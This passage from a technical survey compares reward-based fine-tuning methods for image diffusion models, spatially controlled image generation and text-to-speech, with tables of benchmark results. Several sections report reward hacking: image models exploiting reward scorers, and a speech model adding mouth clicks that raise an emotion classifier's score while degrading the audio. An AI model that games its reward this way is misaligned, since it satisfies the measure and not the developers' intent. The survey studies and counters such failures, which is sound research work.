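With β = 0.08, the value used for the GenEval run, the effective coefficient is 0.02 for an image with a reward of 0.25 and 0.08 for a perfect image. Bad images can therefore change quickly while good ones stay closer to the source. As the average reward approaches 1, the penalty becomes nearly the same as an ordinary fixed one. Unlike GARDO's penalty, this one needs no auxiliary scorer, but it penalizes a genuinely good image as much as one that gets its high reward by exploiting the reward scorer.

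The table compares the method with DiffusionNFT, Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty, and AWM, which weights the ordinary training loss by each image's advantage. In this comparison, AWM was trained with guidance.

| Reward and method | Control | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model (GenEval; text) | 0.63; 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval: Flow-GRPO, fixed penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
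| GenEval: AWM | 0.86 | 5.25 | 1.06 | 22.12 |
| GenEval: DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| GenEval: centered reward distillation | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO, fixed penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Text: AWM | 0.96 | 5.35 | 0.96 | 22.36 |
| Text: DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Text: centered reward distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

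On GenEval, centered reward distillation scored slightly higher than DiffusionNFT on control and better on every other reported measure. It was the only method in the comparison to raise the Aesthetic Score above the source model's.

The text results are less favourable. Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty matched Zhu and colleagues' method in control and scored about as well on fidelity, though they report that their method trains much faster. AWM had more control, with equal or better Aesthetic and ImageReward scores. Its sample pictures were over-saturated, which apparently doesn't lower these scores. The DiffusionNFT and AWM results come from early checkpoints, chosen from before reward hacking became severe.

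In ablations, letting the moving copy follow the model too quickly sped up training but made the distance from the source unstable, and text prompts produced plain words on flat backgrounds. The reward-dependent penalty made learning faster than a constant one, with little visible loss of quality. Adding it to DiffusionNFT led to fewer white backgrounds while keeping the GenEval reward high. The only evidence on fidelity in these ablations is sample pictures, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure diversity. They acknowledge that training a model on its own samples can make its outputs less varied, and suggest mixing in real data.

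### Separating stability from fidelity

Moving copies stop the push away from bad images from growing out of control, but Cao and colleagues found that they can also change what the model learns from good ones. In the DiffusionNFT example, an image with r = 0.75 gives v_θ a target of 0.7, even though the true velocity is 1. The model learns to make a mixture of the good image and what the copy would have produced.

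Advantage-Gated Adaptation trains on the full target for good images and uses the copy only to set the size of the push away from bad ones. A separate penalty relative to the frozen, guided source protects fidelity. In one test on written words, the copy set the update for good images too. Text accuracy rose at first, while ImageReward fell from the start. Accuracy then collapsed to 0.34, and ImageReward ended at −1.74. In the same setting, the full method reached a text accuracy of 0.94 and an ImageReward of 0.83.

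DiffusionNFT was also sensitive to how quickly its copy was updated. With PickScore as the reward, its final score was 17.06 when the copy updated slowly throughout, and 22.25 and 22.39 under two schedules that updated it quickly at first. Cao and colleagues' method scored between 22.75 and 23.37 under all three schedules.

With guidance in training and testing, Cao and colleagues' method reached 0.96 on GenEval and kept ImageReward at 0.97, slightly above the source's 0.92. Without guidance, it scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.54 on ImageReward, but part of that gap comes from testing without guidance. In the text experiment, which used guidance at test time in both cases, the guided version raised accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97 but lowered ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.79. A guided reference therefore seems to improve control more reliably than fidelity. It may also reduce variety, since guidance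 trades variety for quality, but Cao and colleagues did not measure this.

### Changing the anchor at sampling time

All of these methods fix the balance between reward and fidelity during training. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, let the user change it afterwards. At every sampling step, Reinforcement Learning Guidance combines the velocities predicted by the source and the trained model:

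v = (1 − w) · v_source + w · v_trained

The source model corresponds to w = 0 and the trained model to w = 1. Values between them interpolate, and values above 1 exaggerate what training changed. In terms of probabilities, the combination aims at a distribution proportional to

π_source^(1−w) · π_trained^w

If the trained model is the tilted distribution π_source · exp(r/β), applying the weight w gives π_source · exp(w · r/β), which has the same effect as training with the coefficient β/w. In the apple example, a model trained at β = 0.2 draws acceptable pictures 59% of the time. Setting w = 2 would reproduce the β = 0.1 model, which draws them 40% of the time, and setting w = 0.4 would reproduce the β = 0.5 model, which draws them 33% of the time.

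The equivalence assumes that training reached the KL-penalised optimum. Jin and colleagues note that GRPO's optimum has a different form, so for most of the image models discussed here, β/w is only an analogy. The equivalence also assumes that combining velocities at every noise level samples from the combined distribution. This isn't guaranteed, because adding noise to a product of two distributions doesn't give the product of their noised versions.

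In a one-dimensional test that came close to meeting these conditions, the samples matched the formula's prediction well. The source had 70% of its probability in a cluster around −2.5 and 30% in one around 2.5, and the reward was 0.1x. With β = 0.3, the formula puts about 70% of the probability in the right-hand cluster at w = 1 and 93% at w = 2.

Image models departed from the theory. Under the exact formula, the average reward can't fall as w rises, because its slope is the variance of the reward divided by β. But for a model trained to produce large image files, the average file size relative to the source's rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Each average covers 180 images, so noise may explain some of the fall.

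The clearest measured trade-off comes from Flow-GRPO's text model:

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 83.8% | 5.25 |
| 1.0 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
| 2.2 | 92.1% | 5.07 |
| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

The first 24 percentage points of accuracy lowered the Aesthetic Score by 0.12. The last 4.4 points, from w = 1 to w = 2.8, came with a drop of 0.20, about nine times as much per point. Extrapolation therefore raises control but lowers fidelity quickly. The GenEval score rose from 93.2% to 94.4% at w = 1.4 and then levelled off. For a model trained on PickScore, raising w from 1 to 2.6 raised PickScore from 23.29 to 23.59 and the Aesthetic Score from 6.45 to 6.68, while ImageReward fell from 1.40 to 1.37. Jin and colleagues don't report diversity for these settings.

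Every sampling step runs both networks, which roughly doubles the computation for each image. With classifier-free guidance, each step makes four predictions instead of two. The extra computation is needed for as long as people use the model, whereas a training anchor adds none after training ends.

### Matching the anchor to the cause

| Method | What it needs | Added cost | Loss it mainly addresses |
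|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO | Two reliable auxiliary scorers and an image-feature network | Extra scoring during training | Exploited errors that the auxiliary scorers can detect, and concentration |
| Centered reward distillation | A reward scaled from 0 to 1 and a good guided source | Guided source predictions during training | Drift, and late exploitation of the reward |
| Reinforcement Learning Guidance | Both models at sampling time | About twice the computation per image | Too much or too little movement along the direction already learned |

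None of the three methods can remove the movement that control itself requires.

Reinforcement Learning Guidance can undo some concentration after training, but only by giving up some control. Suppose the source draws three apples in a bowl as often as in an orchard, while the trained model draws the bowl 99% of the time. With w = 0.5, the ideal combination of the two draws the bowl 91% of the time and the orchard 9%. This setting also brings back some of the source's wrong counts. GARDO's diversity rule doesn't require this trade-off, because it gives extra credit only to images that score above their group's average.

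## Edges, depth maps and segmentation masks as image controls

A prompt gives only rough control over where things appear in a picture, so users who need more precision can add a map as a second condition. A segmentation mask assigns each pixel to a class such as "wall" or "bed", a depth map gives each pixel's distance from the camera, and an edge map marks outlines. Researchers measure control by extracting the same kind of map from the generated picture and comparing it with the requested one.

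Methods that use edges, depth maps or segmentation masks as controls usually start from ControlNet, which attaches a trainable copy of part of Stable Diffusion to the frozen original. The copy takes the control map as input and learns from real images paired with their maps. Its only loss is the ordinary diffusion loss, so training includes no test of whether a finished image matches its map.

Several later methods add such a check. They backpropagate a reward's gradient through the model or learn from preference comparisons. None uses a policy gradient as GRPO does, so their results test the trade-off between control and fidelity under different optimisers. Most also keep the diffusion loss on real pictures, which anchors the model to data instead of to an earlier version of itself.

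### Rewarding an estimate of the finished picture

*ControlNet++* (Li et al., 2024) uses a map extractor D as the reward model. Its consistency loss is the difference between the requested map c and D(x₀′), the map extracted from an estimate x₀′ of the finished picture. This difference is the classification error at each pixel for segmentation, and the mean squared error for depth and edges.

The method uses an estimate because following derivatives through all 50 sampling steps would take about 340 gigabytes of memory for one picture. Li and colleagues add noise to a real training picture and let the network estimate the clean version in one step:

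x₀′ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ) / √α_t

Here x_t is the noisy picture and ε_θ is the noise that the network predicts. The number α_t falls from 1 for a clean picture towards 0 for pure noise. Any error in the predicted noise reaches the estimate multiplied by √((1 − α_t)/α_t), which is 0.58 at α_t = 0.75 but 4.9 at α_t = 0.04. At high noise the estimate is too distorted for the extractor to read, so the reward applies only when t is at most 200 on a scale that runs to about 1,000:

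total loss = diffusion loss + λ · consistency loss, if t ≤ 200

total loss = diffusion loss, otherwise

Li and colleagues set λ between 0.5 and 10 depending on the kind of map, but they don't report a sweep of its value. When they removed the diffusion loss, the images became severely distorted.

This data anchor and a KL penalty discourage different errors. A KL penalty averages over the trained model's own outputs, so it heavily penalises any output that the source model would almost never produce. The diffusion loss averages over real pictures and approximates KL(data ‖ π) plus a constant, so it strongly discourages the model from losing kinds of picture that the data contain, but only weakly discourages occasional new artefacts. For example, if a model matches the data 90% of the time and draws an artefact that never occurs in the data the other 10%, KL(data ‖ π) is only ln(1/0.9), or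 0.11 nats, while KL(π ‖ data) is infinite.

### Control and FID under ControlNet++

Researchers score control differently for each kind of map. For masks, they use mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the area where the requested and drawn masks overlap by the area that either one covers, then average over classes. If the requested bed and the drawn bed each cover 100 pixels and overlap on 80, the score for that class is 80/120, or 67%. For depth, they use the root-mean-square difference between the two maps. For edges, they use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 when the two maps are identical, and the F1 score, which combines the share of drawn edges that were requested with the share of requested edges that were drawn.

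The table gives each score for ControlNet and then for ControlNet++. ADE20K and COCO-Stuff are collections of photographs with human-labelled masks.

| Map | Control measure | Control | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, ADE20K | mIoU | 32.55 → 43.64 | 33.28 → 29.49 |
| Mask, COCO-Stuff | mIoU | 27.46 → 34.56 | 21.33 → 19.29 |
| Depth | Error (lower is better) | 35.90 → 28.32 | 17.76 → 16.66 |
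| Soft edges (HED) | SSIM | 0.762 → 0.810 | 15.41 → 15.01 |
| Line drawing (LineArt) | SSIM | 0.705 → 0.840 | 17.44 → 13.88 |
| Sharp edges (Canny) | F1 | 34.65 → 37.04 | 14.73 → 18.23 |

Control improved for every kind of map, and FID improved for all but Canny edges. The gain on ADE20K is larger than it looks, because the same extractor scores only about 55 even on real photographs. Agreement with the prompt, measured by CLIP, fell slightly for depth and all three kinds of edge.

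In a test with segmentation masks, 20 people compared images from four methods. They picked ControlNet++'s image as the best match to the mask 77% of the time and ControlNet's 17% of the time. For image quality, they picked ControlNet++ 26.1% of the time and ControlNet 25.8%, both close to the 25% expected by chance.

The mask and depth results are more convincing than the edge results, because Li and colleagues tested them with a stronger extractor than the one in the reward. For edges, they used the same extractor for both the reward and the test. The quality of the reward model also mattered. With a weak segmentation model as the reward, mIoU was 31.96, slightly below ControlNet's score without any reward.

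Most of the improvement on ADE20K came from the noisier sampling steps, where the reward was never applied. Using the trained model for those steps and the original ControlNet for the rest gave an mIoU of 41.46, while the reverse gave 38.03. Training on nearly clean images changes weights that all the steps share, so it also alters how the model lays out a scene.

### Comparing two maps for one picture

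DPO could also improve control if the preferred picture in each pair were the one that followed the control more closely. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CPO* for human poses, where the control map marks the positions of joints. They generated 20 pictures per pose and paired the best match with the worst. They kept a pair only if the better match also scored at least 0.2 higher on ImageReward, which removed about half the pairs. Even so, one preferred picture had a round artefact on the back of a motorcycle. DPO trains the model towards the whole preferred picture, so it can reinforce the artefact along with the pose.

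Condition preference optimization (CPO) avoids this by keeping the picture fixed and comparing two maps. The preferred map c⁺ belongs to a real picture. To get the rejected map c⁻, the researchers generate a picture from c⁺ and extract its map, which contains the generator's typical mistakes. The network then predicts the noise in the same noisy real picture twice, once with each map:

d = squared error with c⁺ − squared error with c⁻

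The loss is proportional to max(d + m, 0), where m is a small margin. Suppose the squared errors are 0.300 with c⁺ and 0.304 with c⁻. Then d is −0.004, and with m = 0.01 the max term is 0.006, so training widens the gap between the errors. Once the gap reaches 0.01, the term is zero and no longer widens it.

Colour, style and any flaws in the picture are the same in both predictions, so they can't determine which map is preferred. But d can also fall because predictions with c⁻ get worse, even if those with c⁺ don't improve. The margin limits this, and Lyu and colleagues also add the ordinary diffusion loss with weight λ. CPO doesn't need an estimate of the finished picture, so it can train at every noise level.

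Lyu and colleagues started from ControlNet++ for most maps and from ControlNet for poses. They measured pose control with a precision score out of 100. Some starting scores differ from those above because they retested the public ControlNet++ models.

| Map | Control before and after CPO | FID before and after CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, ADE20K | 43.64 → 44.81 | 30.24 → 30.30 |
| Mask, COCO-Stuff | 34.56 → 35.49 | 19.79 → 19.30 |
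| Depth (error) | 28.32 → 27.49 | 16.66 → 15.88 |
| Soft edges | 0.810 → 0.820 | 15.01 → 13.35 |
| Line drawing | 0.840 → 0.845 | 13.88 → 13.35 |
| Canny edges | 38.03 → 39.28 | 20.16 → 19.69 |
| Pose, COCO-Pose | 72.53 → 87.98 | 42.02 → 39.21 |
| Pose, HumanArt | 34.52 → 45.71 | 32.22 → 39.94 |

Lyu and colleagues report slightly better control than ControlNet++, while FID either improved or barely changed. They give no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

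HumanArt is the clear exception. It consists mostly of cartoon-style pictures, but the pose model was trained only on photographs from COCO-Pose. Lyu and colleagues attribute the worse FID to this mismatch. A data loss on photographs can't preserve a model's ability to draw cartoons, and may even weaken it. A KL penalty computed on cartoon prompts would at least have penalized the change. If the model had been evaluated only on COCO-Pose, the training would have seemed to improve both control and fidelity.

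To compare CPO with DPO fairly, Lyu and colleagues tested five checkpoints from each pose run. CPO had a lower FID at the same level of control, as one would expect if the model also learns unwanted features from DPO's pairs.

They also varied the weight of the data loss on ADE20K, which shows the trade-off directly:

| Weight λ of the data loss | mIoU | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.01 | 31.37 |
| 0.05 | 44.81 | 30.30 |
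| 0.15 | 44.09 | 29.98 |
| 1 | 39.01 | 30.80 |

Reducing the data loss weight λ from 0.15 to 0 raised control by 1.9 points and worsened FID by 1.4. At λ = 1, both scores were worse than at 0.15, and control fell below that of the ControlNet++ model that training started from. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the data loss then dominates and pulls the model back towards ControlNet's behaviour. Removing the data loss had ruined the pictures in ControlNet++, but it did not do so here, and they report that people can't always see the difference in quality.

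Guidance strength, a sampling setting, had a larger effect on FID than anything in this table. Lowering it from the standard 7.5 to 3 raised mIoU from 44.81 to 46.40 and improved FID from 30.30 to 27.21, with a small loss of agreement with the prompt. We may therefore learn little about the best balance each training method can reach by comparing them at a single guidance strength.

Replacing the network that reads the map with one based on DINOv2 raised the Canny F1 score from 39.28 to 44.81 and lowered FID from 19.69 to 14.62, about the same as the original ControlNet's FID. So following Canny edges more closely does not have to raise FID.

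### Extending the reward to noisier steps

Early sampling steps determine a picture's layout, yet ControlNet++ applies its reward only near the end of sampling. In *Heeding the Inner Voice*, Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025) extended the reward to more noise levels while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow depth maps. They also tested their own method, InnerControl, which trains a small network to estimate the depth map from the generator's internal features and penalises any mismatch with the requested map.

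| Training | Depth error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 33.95 | 18.61 |
| Reward on the last 200 noise levels | 29.66 | 18.51 |
| Reward on the last 400 | 27.63 | 18.59 |
| Reward on the last 920 | 25.70 | 22.43 |
| Reward on the last 400, feature loss on 920 | 26.09 | 18.29 |

FID stayed level up to 400 noise levels but rose sharply at 920, where the pictures had unexpected lines and irregular edges. Konovalova and colleagues attribute the damage to the one-step estimate, which is so blurred at high noise that the depth extractor gives wrong readings, and the model is then trained on them. Better depth control evidently did not require the higher FID, since InnerControl achieved almost as much control without the damage. This worked because the internal features show the layout even when the estimated picture is blurred.

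The first row is also a fairer baseline than the public ControlNet, which has a depth error of 35.90. Further training without the reward seems to account for nearly a third of the improvement from 35.90 to 29.66.

On FLUX.1, a larger model, the reward did much more harm. Applied to the last 200 noise levels, it raised FID from 16.0 to 23.6. Part of its gain in control was also specific to the extractor. The reward used DPT-Hybrid, and the usual test uses DPT-Large, a related model. Konovalova and colleagues measured the same pictures again with Depth Anything V2, which played no part in training:

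| Extractor used for the test | No reward | Reward only | Feature loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT-Large | 33.1 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 33.9 | 32.4 | 28.9 | 31.5 |

The reward's improvement shrinks from 3.9 to 1.5 when measured with the independent extractor. The feature loss alone gives the lowest error on that measure and leaves FID at 15.8. Adding the reward makes both that error and FID worse, although the usual test shows better control.

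Another way to deal with unreliable readings is to give them less weight. *Ctrl-U* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of each reward and reduces the influence of uncertain ones. Konovalova and colleagues retrained this method and their own on Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the same settings:

| Map | Control, Ctrl-U | Control, InnerControl | FID, Ctrl-U | FID, InnerControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft edges (SSIM) | 0.820 | 0.826 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
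| Depth (error) | 26.50 | 26.09 | 18.67 | 18.29 |
| Line drawing (SSIM) | 0.810 | 0.850 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Mask, ADE20K (mIoU) | 36.95 | 40.22 | 35.00 | 37.65 |

InnerControl has better control for all four maps, but its FID is worse for line drawings and masks, where its advantage in control is largest, and better for the other two. Four comparisons can't establish a rule, but another result for masks fits this pattern, since doubling the weight of the feature loss raised mIoU from 40.22 to 41.68 and worsened FID from 37.7 to 40.9.

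### A distillation loss as the anchor

Jia and colleagues worked with models that produce a picture in only two steps. Developers make these models by distillation, training them to jump directly to the point that a slower teacher model would reach in many steps. Fine-tuning them with the ordinary diffusion loss destroys this ability and gives blurry pictures, so the team kept the distillation loss as their anchor and computed it on 700,000 generated pictures with prompts.

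The reward in this experiment was ImageReward, so it tests the anchor and not spatial control. The method trains a differentiable substitute for the ImageReward score and updates it as the generator changes. A plot shows FID against ImageReward for this method and three others at five checkpoints, from 1,000 to 5,000 updates.

Jia and colleagues describe a trade-off between ImageReward and FID even when a distillation loss anchors the model. Their method had the best balance in the plot. At its lowest-FID checkpoint, it had raised ImageReward from 0.781 to 0.998, while the other methods reached 0.821 to 0.836 at theirs. Every method used the distillation loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. The plot also can't show how much fidelity the loss preserved, because its weight did not vary.

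### Why FID often changes so little

One likely reason is that the map already determines much of the picture. Researchers usually extract the test maps from real pictures and compute FID against pictures from the same collection, so a generated room whose walls, bed and window follow the map more closely also resembles the reference pictures more closely. Learning to draw exactly six flowers doesn't automatically bring the generated pictures closer to the reference in this way.

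Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) improved both control and FID in *PixelControl*. Their model generates pixels directly, whereas Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture that can lose fine detail. They kept the usual training loss and added a consistency loss that compares maps at four resolutions, from 64 to 512 pixels wide. The added loss reduced relative depth error from 0.223 to 0.167 and the average distance between requested and drawn edges from 12.9 to 5.7. Average FID improved from 35.8 to 32.7. The model without this loss followed its maps poorly, which left plenty of room for both scores to improve.

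Keeping the data loss and limiting the reward to a range of steps probably also help, but they don't guarantee a small drop in fidelity. The FLUX.1 run did both, and its FID still rose by 7.6. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the data loss did not prevent the damage when the reward covered 920 noise levels. Limiting the reward to steps where the extractor is accurate seems to matter more for that model, but this doesn't explain why FLUX.1 was so much more vulnerable.

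FID may also not reflect changes that people notice. In a study with 14 participants, Konovalova and colleagues compared pictures from FLUX.1 trained with InnerControl and with ControlNet++. The FIDs were close, at 22.5 and 23.6 respectively, but people preferred the appearance of InnerControl's pictures 98% of the time. They also compared InnerControl with FLUX.2 klein, which received the depth map as an ordinary input image. FLUX.2 klein had a worse FID, at 26.2, yet people preferred the appearance of its pictures 69% of the time.

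The effect on diversity remains unknown. A mask of a bedroom fixes the position of the bed but not its colour, the materials or the lighting. FID could miss a loss of variety among pictures made from the same mask, for example if they all had white sheets and grey walls. Li and colleagues generated four sets of pictures to average their scores, so comparing the four pictures for each input could have revealed such a loss.

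## Words, emotion and emphasis in speech

A written sentence determines little about how it should be spoken, whereas a depth map determines much of a picture. Text-to-speech systems therefore often take several conditions at once: the words, the speaker's voice (usually as a short recording to imitate), and sometimes an emotion or a word to stress. The model determines everything else, including most of the prosody, which is the rhythm, pauses and changes in pitch. Prosody can change the meaning of a sentence. For example, stressing "Tuesday" in "Your appointment is on Tuesday" corrects the day, while stressing "your" corrects whose appointment it is.

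In many current systems, a language model turns the text into speech tokens, a second network turns the tokens into acoustic features, and a third produces the sound wave. Reinforcement learning most often changes the language model.

### Scoring speech

To check the words, researchers run a speech recogniser on the output and compare its transcript with the requested text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (words in the text)

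If the recogniser outputs "Your appointment is Thursday", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. Both rates can exceed 100% because there is no limit on extra words or characters.

Speaker similarity is the cosine between two feature vectors, one from the generated speech and one from the reference recording. The score depends on the network that produces the vectors. In a Chinese test in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a rival system scored higher than the paper's own system with one network (0.818 against 0.792) but lower with another (0.806 against 0.847).

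*VoiceTTA* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures pitch variation by dividing the standard deviation of the voice's fundamental frequency by its mean. A voice that averages 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 40 scores 0.20. If the standard deviation falls to 10, the score is 0.05 and the voice sounds much flatter.

This measures variation within one recording, so diversity between recordings needs another measure. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a common measure of pitch distance had a correlation of only 0.30 with listeners' judgements of how much two recordings differed (*Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*). Their own measure, which converts each recording into a sequence of speech units and counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, had a correlation of 0.77.

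Listeners either rate each recording from 1 to 5 or choose between two recordings. The average rating is called the mean opinion score. Researchers often convert the choices into Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

### Fewer errors and flatter pitch

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech model with GRPO on a transcription reward:

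R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

U_c is 1 for a perfect transcript and falls as the character error rate rises. U_ℓ is higher when the recogniser assigns the requested text a higher probability. Their weighted harmonic mean stays low if either is low, but neither measures pitch.

The models were tested on 50 sentences from call-centre conversations. Twenty-seven people cast 596 votes, each time choosing the recording with the more natural pitch and flow.

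| Model | Character error rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Preference training, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| Preference training, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| Preference training, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

Training with GRPO removed about 7 errors per 1,000 characters, but the model's pitch varied less and listeners found its speech monotonous. The Elo gap of 396 points means listeners would prefer the original model about 91% of the time.

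Adding speaker similarity to the reward raised similarity but made training unstable. The model often spoke the whole text and then kept generating sound, because it never produced the token that ends an utterance. Any words the recogniser transcribes from the extra sound count as errors, which may explain much of the 42.63% error rate. Listeners still preferred this model's prosody to that of the accurate but monotonous model.

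Shin and colleagues suggest that the model had partly hacked the reward. But the reward also penalises character errors, so unstable optimisation seems at least as likely. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) saw similar failures with another speech model in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*. Some of its samples repeated tokens and never stopped, and GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps despite a KL coefficient of 0.1.

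A transcription reward does not always have this effect on prosody. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) also combines character errors with the recogniser's confidence, and reports better naturalness. Shin and colleagues don't report a KL coefficient, so it is unclear whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the collapse in their model.

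### Asking listeners instead

To fix this, they used DPO on human choices. In each of three rounds, the current model generated pairs of recordings, people marked the more natural recording in 200 pairs, and training moved the model towards those choices. The reference model was the one from the start of each round.

Round 2 had the highest Elo, but it led the original model by only 40 points, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons. The votes were spread over nine systems, so each system was in only about 130 comparisons, and this lead could easily be due to chance. Listeners rated rounds 1 and 3 below the original model, and all three rounds had more transcription errors than the original. Because the preference training started from the original model, the experiment shows a way to avoid the collapse but does not test whether the method can repair a collapsed model.

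DPO alone doesn't protect prosody. Yang and colleagues tested two speech models that other researchers had trained with DPO to speak more intelligibly. Prosodic diversity on audiobook sentences fell by 18.8% in one and 2.9% in the other. Shin and colleagues' preference pairs helped because people had chosen them for natural prosody.

### Clicks that passed for emotion

An emotion reward usually comes from a classifier that labels speech as happy, sad, angry and so on. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied DiffRO, which uses the gradient of such a classifier's score to train the language model. The model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts of air on consonants such as "p". These raised the classifier's score but made the speech sound worse, which is reward hacking in the narrow sense.

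Kim and Sim smoothed an image reward without changing the reward model. Wang and colleagues instead retrained the classifier, using 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one man speaking with five emotions. They made three changes:

- Softer labels. For a happy recording, the target is 92% happy and 2% for each other emotion, which discourages overconfidence.
- Mixed recordings. They overlay part of one recording on another and divide the label between the two emotions according to the length and loudness of the added part. The score should then change gradually between emotions.
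- Adversarial training. They shift the classifier's internal features in the direction that most increases its error, and train it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty listeners rated 50 sentences from each system. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised training on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
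| DiffRO with the original classifier | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO, with the retrained classifier | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

RRPO had the best average on both measures. Its gain in naturalness over DiffRO is the clearest result, since the gain in emotion is about as large as the uncertainty. The published objective has no KL penalty, so the classifier was the only protection against artefacts.

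The retrained classifier also recognised emotions better in three other collections of speech. For example, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 81.7% on a Mandarin set and from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English one. These gains show that it generalises better, but a more direct test would be to add clicks to neutral recordings and see whether the score rises.

Models can also exploit a reward for good pacing. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained a reward model on the speech of experts, who talk slowly to older listeners. Training with GRPO then produced speech with too many pauses and drawn-out sounds. The reward model scored this speech at about 3.5 or more, compared with 2.67 for real recordings, but listeners rated it among the lowest in the study.

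### When two controls compete

Clicks reflect a conflict between control and quality, but two conditions that the user sets, the emotion and the words, can also conflict with each other. In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) attribute this to speech tokens that carry words and emotion together, so a change that strengthens the emotion can damage the words.

Their reward model separates the tokens into a content stream, which it trains to predict the transcript, and a style stream, which it trains to predict emotion. It then scores short frames, words and whole sentences. They also removed groups of rewards to see what each contributed:

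| Rewards used | Word error rate | Emotional similarity to real speech | Predicted audio quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 5.42% | 0.641 | 3.63 |
| Emotion only | 13.61% | 0.584 | 3.59 |
| Content only | 3.80% | 0.637 | 3.78 |
| Both (HPRO) | 4.02% | 0.672 | 3.73 |

Adding the emotion rewards to the content rewards improved emotional similarity by 0.035, but it also raised the word error rate by 0.22 percentage points and lowered predicted quality by 0.05. The higher error rate shows a conflict between two controls, and the lower quality shows a conflict between control and quality. Both losses are small, and the full method still beats the supervised model on all three measures.

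The emotion-only run did far more damage, despite a weak KL penalty. Even its emotional similarity fell below the starting value, so it didn't improve emotion at the expense of words. The speech may have become too distorted to convey emotion, or the model may have exploited the emotion rewards. Nie and colleagues introduce HPRO's rewards in stages but applied them all at once in this test. However, the last row matches their staged result exactly, so that run may differ from the others in its schedule as well as its rewards.

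VoiceTTA shows the same pattern for words and voice. It adapts a speech model to an unusual speaker by training a few added input vectors for 50 steps, without a KL penalty.

| Rewards used | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 3.19% | 0.57 |
| Words only | 3.10% | 0.43 |
| Voice and style only | 7.04% | 0.67 |
| All | 3.12% | 0.64 |

Rewarding the words alone lowered similarity by 0.14. The model trained on all the rewards had almost the same word error rate as that run and a higher similarity than the source, so most of the loss in the single-reward runs was avoidable. Some conflict remains, because the combined run fell short of the best single-reward scores by 0.02 percentage points of word error and 0.03 of similarity. Listeners rated naturalness at 3.36 before adaptation and 3.35 after.

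The weights still matter. In *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), raising the weight on predicted audio quality from 0.2 to 1.0 made quality improve faster and speaker similarity improve more slowly. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, use a threshold to protect the words:

reward = 0, if the character error rate is above the threshold

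reward = style score − λ · character error rate, otherwise

Speech gets no reward for its style unless its words meet the threshold, whereas a weighted sum would let a very expressive style make up for unintelligible words.

### A reward for emphasis

If a transcription reward flattens speech, one answer is to reward the prosody that users want. *EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) does this for stress on chosen words. Its reward combines word errors, speaker similarity and the balanced accuracy of an emphasis detector, which is the average of its accuracy on stressed words and its accuracy on unstressed words. If a five-word sentence should have one stressed word and the detector detects none, ordinary accuracy is 80% but balanced accuracy is 50%.

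GRPO trains only a small network that chooses the recording's total length in 0.1-second steps. A KL penalty (β = 0.04) keeps this network close to its starting point. The model that produces the speech stays frozen, but it can use extra time to lengthen the stressed word.

The next table gives the F1 score for the requested stresses, measured with a second detector. The last column shows how often listeners preferred the emphasis in EmphTTS and how often they preferred the alternative. In the remaining comparisons, they had no preference.

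| System | Emphasis F1 | Word error rate | EmphTTS preferred / alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length estimated from the reference recording | 0.70 | 3.31% | 35.5% / 32.5% |
| Same, slowed down throughout | 0.71 | 3.22% | 41.7% / 31.7% |
| Length network before GRPO | 0.67 | 4.52% | 43.7% / 30.0% |
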